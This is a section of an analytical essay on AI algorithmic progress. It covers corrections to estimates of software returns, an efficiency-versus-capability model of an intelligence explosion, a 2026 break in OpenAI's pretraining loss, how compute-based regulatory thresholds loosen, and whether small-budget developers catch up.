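### Davidson's two calculations

Scale-dependent methods inflate estimates of r because the historical gains came while computation was growing, whereas computation would stay roughly constant during a software explosion. Davidson accepts this but argues that the size of the bias depends on how developers measure their progress. He illustrates the point with invented figures for a company that trains its best model on 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

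The natural calculation is to estimate how many FLOPs the 2025 methods would have needed to match the 2026 model's performance. If the answer is 10²⁶, the gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should instead train a smaller model with the 2026 methods, using 10²⁵ FLOPs, and estimate how many FLOPs the 2025 methods would need to match that model. If the answer is 2.5 × 10²⁵, the gain is 2.5-fold.

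Davidson guesses that companies use the natural calculation and that rumours of tenfold annual gains come from it. Since companies probably compare models every few months, he concludes that the bias is small. The bias would be much larger if an analyst credited a method invented years ago with everything it saves in today's far larger runs.

The gap between 3.3 and 2.5 is still large enough to change the forecast. In logs, the corrected gain is 24% lower, which would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.91 and change the forecast from accelerating progress to slowing progress. More frequent comparisons make the correction smaller. If the same company compared models every three months, computation would grow only 1.3-fold between comparisons, and the correction would shrink to about 6%, leaving r at 1.13.

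Other writers, including Epoch AI by Davidson's account, see scale-dependence as a reason to doubt that software progress could sustain itself. Their objection is strongest against values of r estimated from public data. These estimates often span a decade in which computation grew many thousandfold, so a guess about what companies do internally doesn't answer the objection. In Forethought's comparison, holding the scale fixed cuts the growth rate by 46%.

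Davidson's correction could also go too far. A company preparing for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs picks methods that suit that size. If it knew its budget would stay at 10²⁵ FLOPs, it would look for methods that work best at that scale, and might gain more than 2.5-fold. Only developers have the runs needed to settle this, and Davidson asks them to publish both calculations.

### Efficiency and capability

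A single r also assumes that quantity can make up for quality. Alec Radford led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and in a model with one r, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper that Karthik Tadepalli published in October 2026, drops this assumption. It separates efficiency, the research that AI produces per unit of computation on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Each has its own return:

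r(efficiency) = λη / β
r(capability) = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

Here η and μ measure how fast efficiency and capability improve as AI technology advances, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. σ measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another, and the paper sets it at 0.61.

An explosion requires the returns for efficiency and capability to each exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it already does, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the fixed stock of chips is spread across all of them and does less of each.

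Tadepalli estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, based on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown. He estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred in 49% of draws, and the return for efficiency was lower than the return for capability in 80%.

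None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

The 49% depends heavily on the data behind the return of 1.07. The paper pools efficiency rates from years when computation was growing, and it doesn't correct for that growth. If Davidson's invented 24% correction applied to these rates, the return would fall to 0.81. The paper also ignores the possibility that a shortage of chips for experiments or training could stop an explosion. Both omissions make an explosion look more likely than it is.

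### A break in OpenAI's loss

If AI-assisted research is already speeding up progress, the component series should show faster improvement. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's series of 13 losses, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an even newer internal model out of the fit.

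According to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR, which published the analysis, now estimates the acceleration at roughly four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

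A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is not a sevenfold change in the pace of effective compute. Loss approaches a minimum that nobody knows, and only the part above the minimum shrinks as effective compute grows. Suppose that part shrinks in proportion to C^−0.155, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use for ordinary text. The two slopes then imply these growth rates for effective compute:

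| Loss above the minimum at the start of the year | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3-fold a year | 11-fold a year |
| 0.3 | 1.6-fold a year | 114-fold a year |

The starting values are guesses, and OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which may follow a different exponent. But in both rows, progress before the break looks far slower than the 14-fold that forecasters treat as normal. In the top row, even the rate after the break is below normal, so OpenAI's pretraining may have been catching up after a long stall. The bottom row would imply a much more dramatic change, and we can't tell from the loss series which row is closer to the truth.

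### Larger runs, delayed research or AI researchers?

The history of the models is consistent with a stall. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve with GPT-5.3.

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the problems were solved, OpenAI could use its accumulated chips for a few larger runs in quick succession. There was time for this, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default against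 which other explanations should be judged.

The evidence for AI-assisted research comes mainly from Anthropic, and from capability scores rather than loss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast (1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI doing research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

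Tadepalli argues that METR's figure of 80% for AI's share is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more chips for experiments. If research labour and research computation grow equally fast, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain under Greenblatt's exponents. AI's share would then be 55% of 80%, or 44%. Tadepalli thinks the exact exponents matter little and expects a share below half in any case.

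Timing is another problem for the AI-research explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the slope of each company's capability trend roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024, when its first reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic's in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so Anthropic's, a year later, may also be an effect of large-scale reinforcement learning.

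Early in 2026, Todd also doubted, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI had made researchers productive enough to cause a large acceleration. Todd suggested looking at the price of computation, which should rise if algorithms improve faster than the supply of chips grows. Rental prices for AI chips did rise in 2026, but demand for running coding agents would also have raised them.

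The explanations predict different things about the terms of the cost identity:

| Explanation of OpenAI's break | FLOPs per base model | Gain from new methods, tested at a fixed scale | When researchers found the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Jump in 2026 | Continues at the old rate | No pattern |
| Delayed research arriving together | With or without a jump | One large step, then the old rate | Mostly 2024 and 2025 |
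| AI-assisted research | With or without a jump | Faster from one model to the next | Mostly 2026 |

OpenAI could fill in most of this table with the training FLOPs of its 13 models and a few small runs using old and new methods. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break, but OpenAI could find out by testing the same models on other text.

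### Why capability scores did not break too

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index started growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon started growing 40% faster that October. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change in trend.

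In a research note of 5 December 2026, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest a reason. Techkoll reports that they think models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason at length. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes, and models can use as many tokens as they need in both indices. OpenAI's models have gained from both lower loss and better use of tokens, in proportions that have changed over time.

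METR says its notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the whole organisation. The hypothesis fits the years before 2026, when o3 far outscored GPT-4o at almost the same loss. For 2026 it needs a further assumption, because if pretraining suddenly contributed much more and capability kept its old pace, the gains from using more tokens must have slowed at about the same time. OpenAI may have moved people and chips from reinforcement learning back to pretraining, but the timing could also be a coincidence, or lower loss on OpenAI's code may add little to benchmark scores.

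Neither the loss series nor the capability index can substitute for the algorithmic term. A forecaster who saw only the loss series would have predicted a surge in capability in 2026, and one who saw only the capability index would have missed the change in pretraining.

### Thresholds loosen at different rates

A regulatory threshold set in FLOPs loosens at the rate of the algorithmic index. For example, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOPs today would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in New York's law after 4.9 years if algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year, 2.1 years if they improve threefold and one year if they improve tenfold.

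Thresholds set in other units loosen at different rates. A dollar threshold loosens as the whole price index falls. A limit on the number of chips loosens as algorithms, utilisation and chip speed improve, regardless of what the chips cost.

*The Closing Window* analyses a stricter system, in which governments ban training above a threshold and move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres. Algorithmic progress weakens this system by reducing the compute needed to train dangerous models. Governments then have to lower the threshold, and clusters that were too small to monitor become large enough to train them.

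A frontier model may take 10,000 chips to train. If the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, 100 of the same chips could do the job in the same time after 4.2 years. At a factor of 60, the fastest rate the paper cites, this would take just over one year. The paper concludes that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough. It describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and predicts that governments wanting to hold AI back for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research.

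These dates, like the forecasts, depend on how progress is divided. A ban on larger runs would also stop the gains that only larger runs produce, so the threshold would loosen more slowly than the historical rate suggests. Methods developed for frontier runs may also save less on a cluster of 100 chips. However, small developers can train on the outputs of stronger models, which is why the catch-up estimates show much faster progress.

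Pachocki proposed that companies adopt a limit on pretraining loss. This limit would not need lowering when pretraining methods improve, because it restricts the result of pretraining rather than the input. But improvements in post-training would weaken it by letting developers get more capability from a model with the same loss.

### Do small budgets catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the frontier. They compare a developer who spends $1,000 on every model with one who starts at $1,000 and raises spending 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. The loss of each follows

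L = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7

Since the loss can't fall below 1.7, extra computation reduces it by less and less. By these formulas, the gap between the two losses widens to about 0.20 after 3.3 years and then narrows to 0.09 after ten, although the large developer by then spends $336 million on each model. The gap starts to narrow sooner if algorithms improve faster, after two years if they improve tenfold a year and after 4.8 years if they improve 1.6-fold.

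If the gap is measured in time instead, the small developer falls further behind. After ten years it has the effective compute that the large developer had after 5.2 years, a delay of 4.8 years, which keeps growing. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the delay at ten years would be 3.3 years.

The remaining gap in loss is also easier to notice than its size suggests. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. For a gap of 0.09, their formula gives about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. Small differences compound in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time completes them only 12% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that large developers keep their lead for longer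 on tasks with several steps.

The argument applies to models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which let developers keep changing what a model learns. They found little evidence either way in benchmark scores. Models that could be run on a fixed budget had been catching up with the best models, but that comparison is about the price of using a model rather than training it. They could judge training cost only by parameter count, and by that measure the gap between cheap models and the best ones looked constant or slightly wider.

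The calculation also applies the same algorithmic gain to both developers. If methods save less in small runs, this overstates the small developer's gain. With the 13-month doubling time from Forethought's fixed-scale comparison, the small developer's efficiency would improve 1.9-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold, and the gap after ten years would be 0.17 instead of 0.09.
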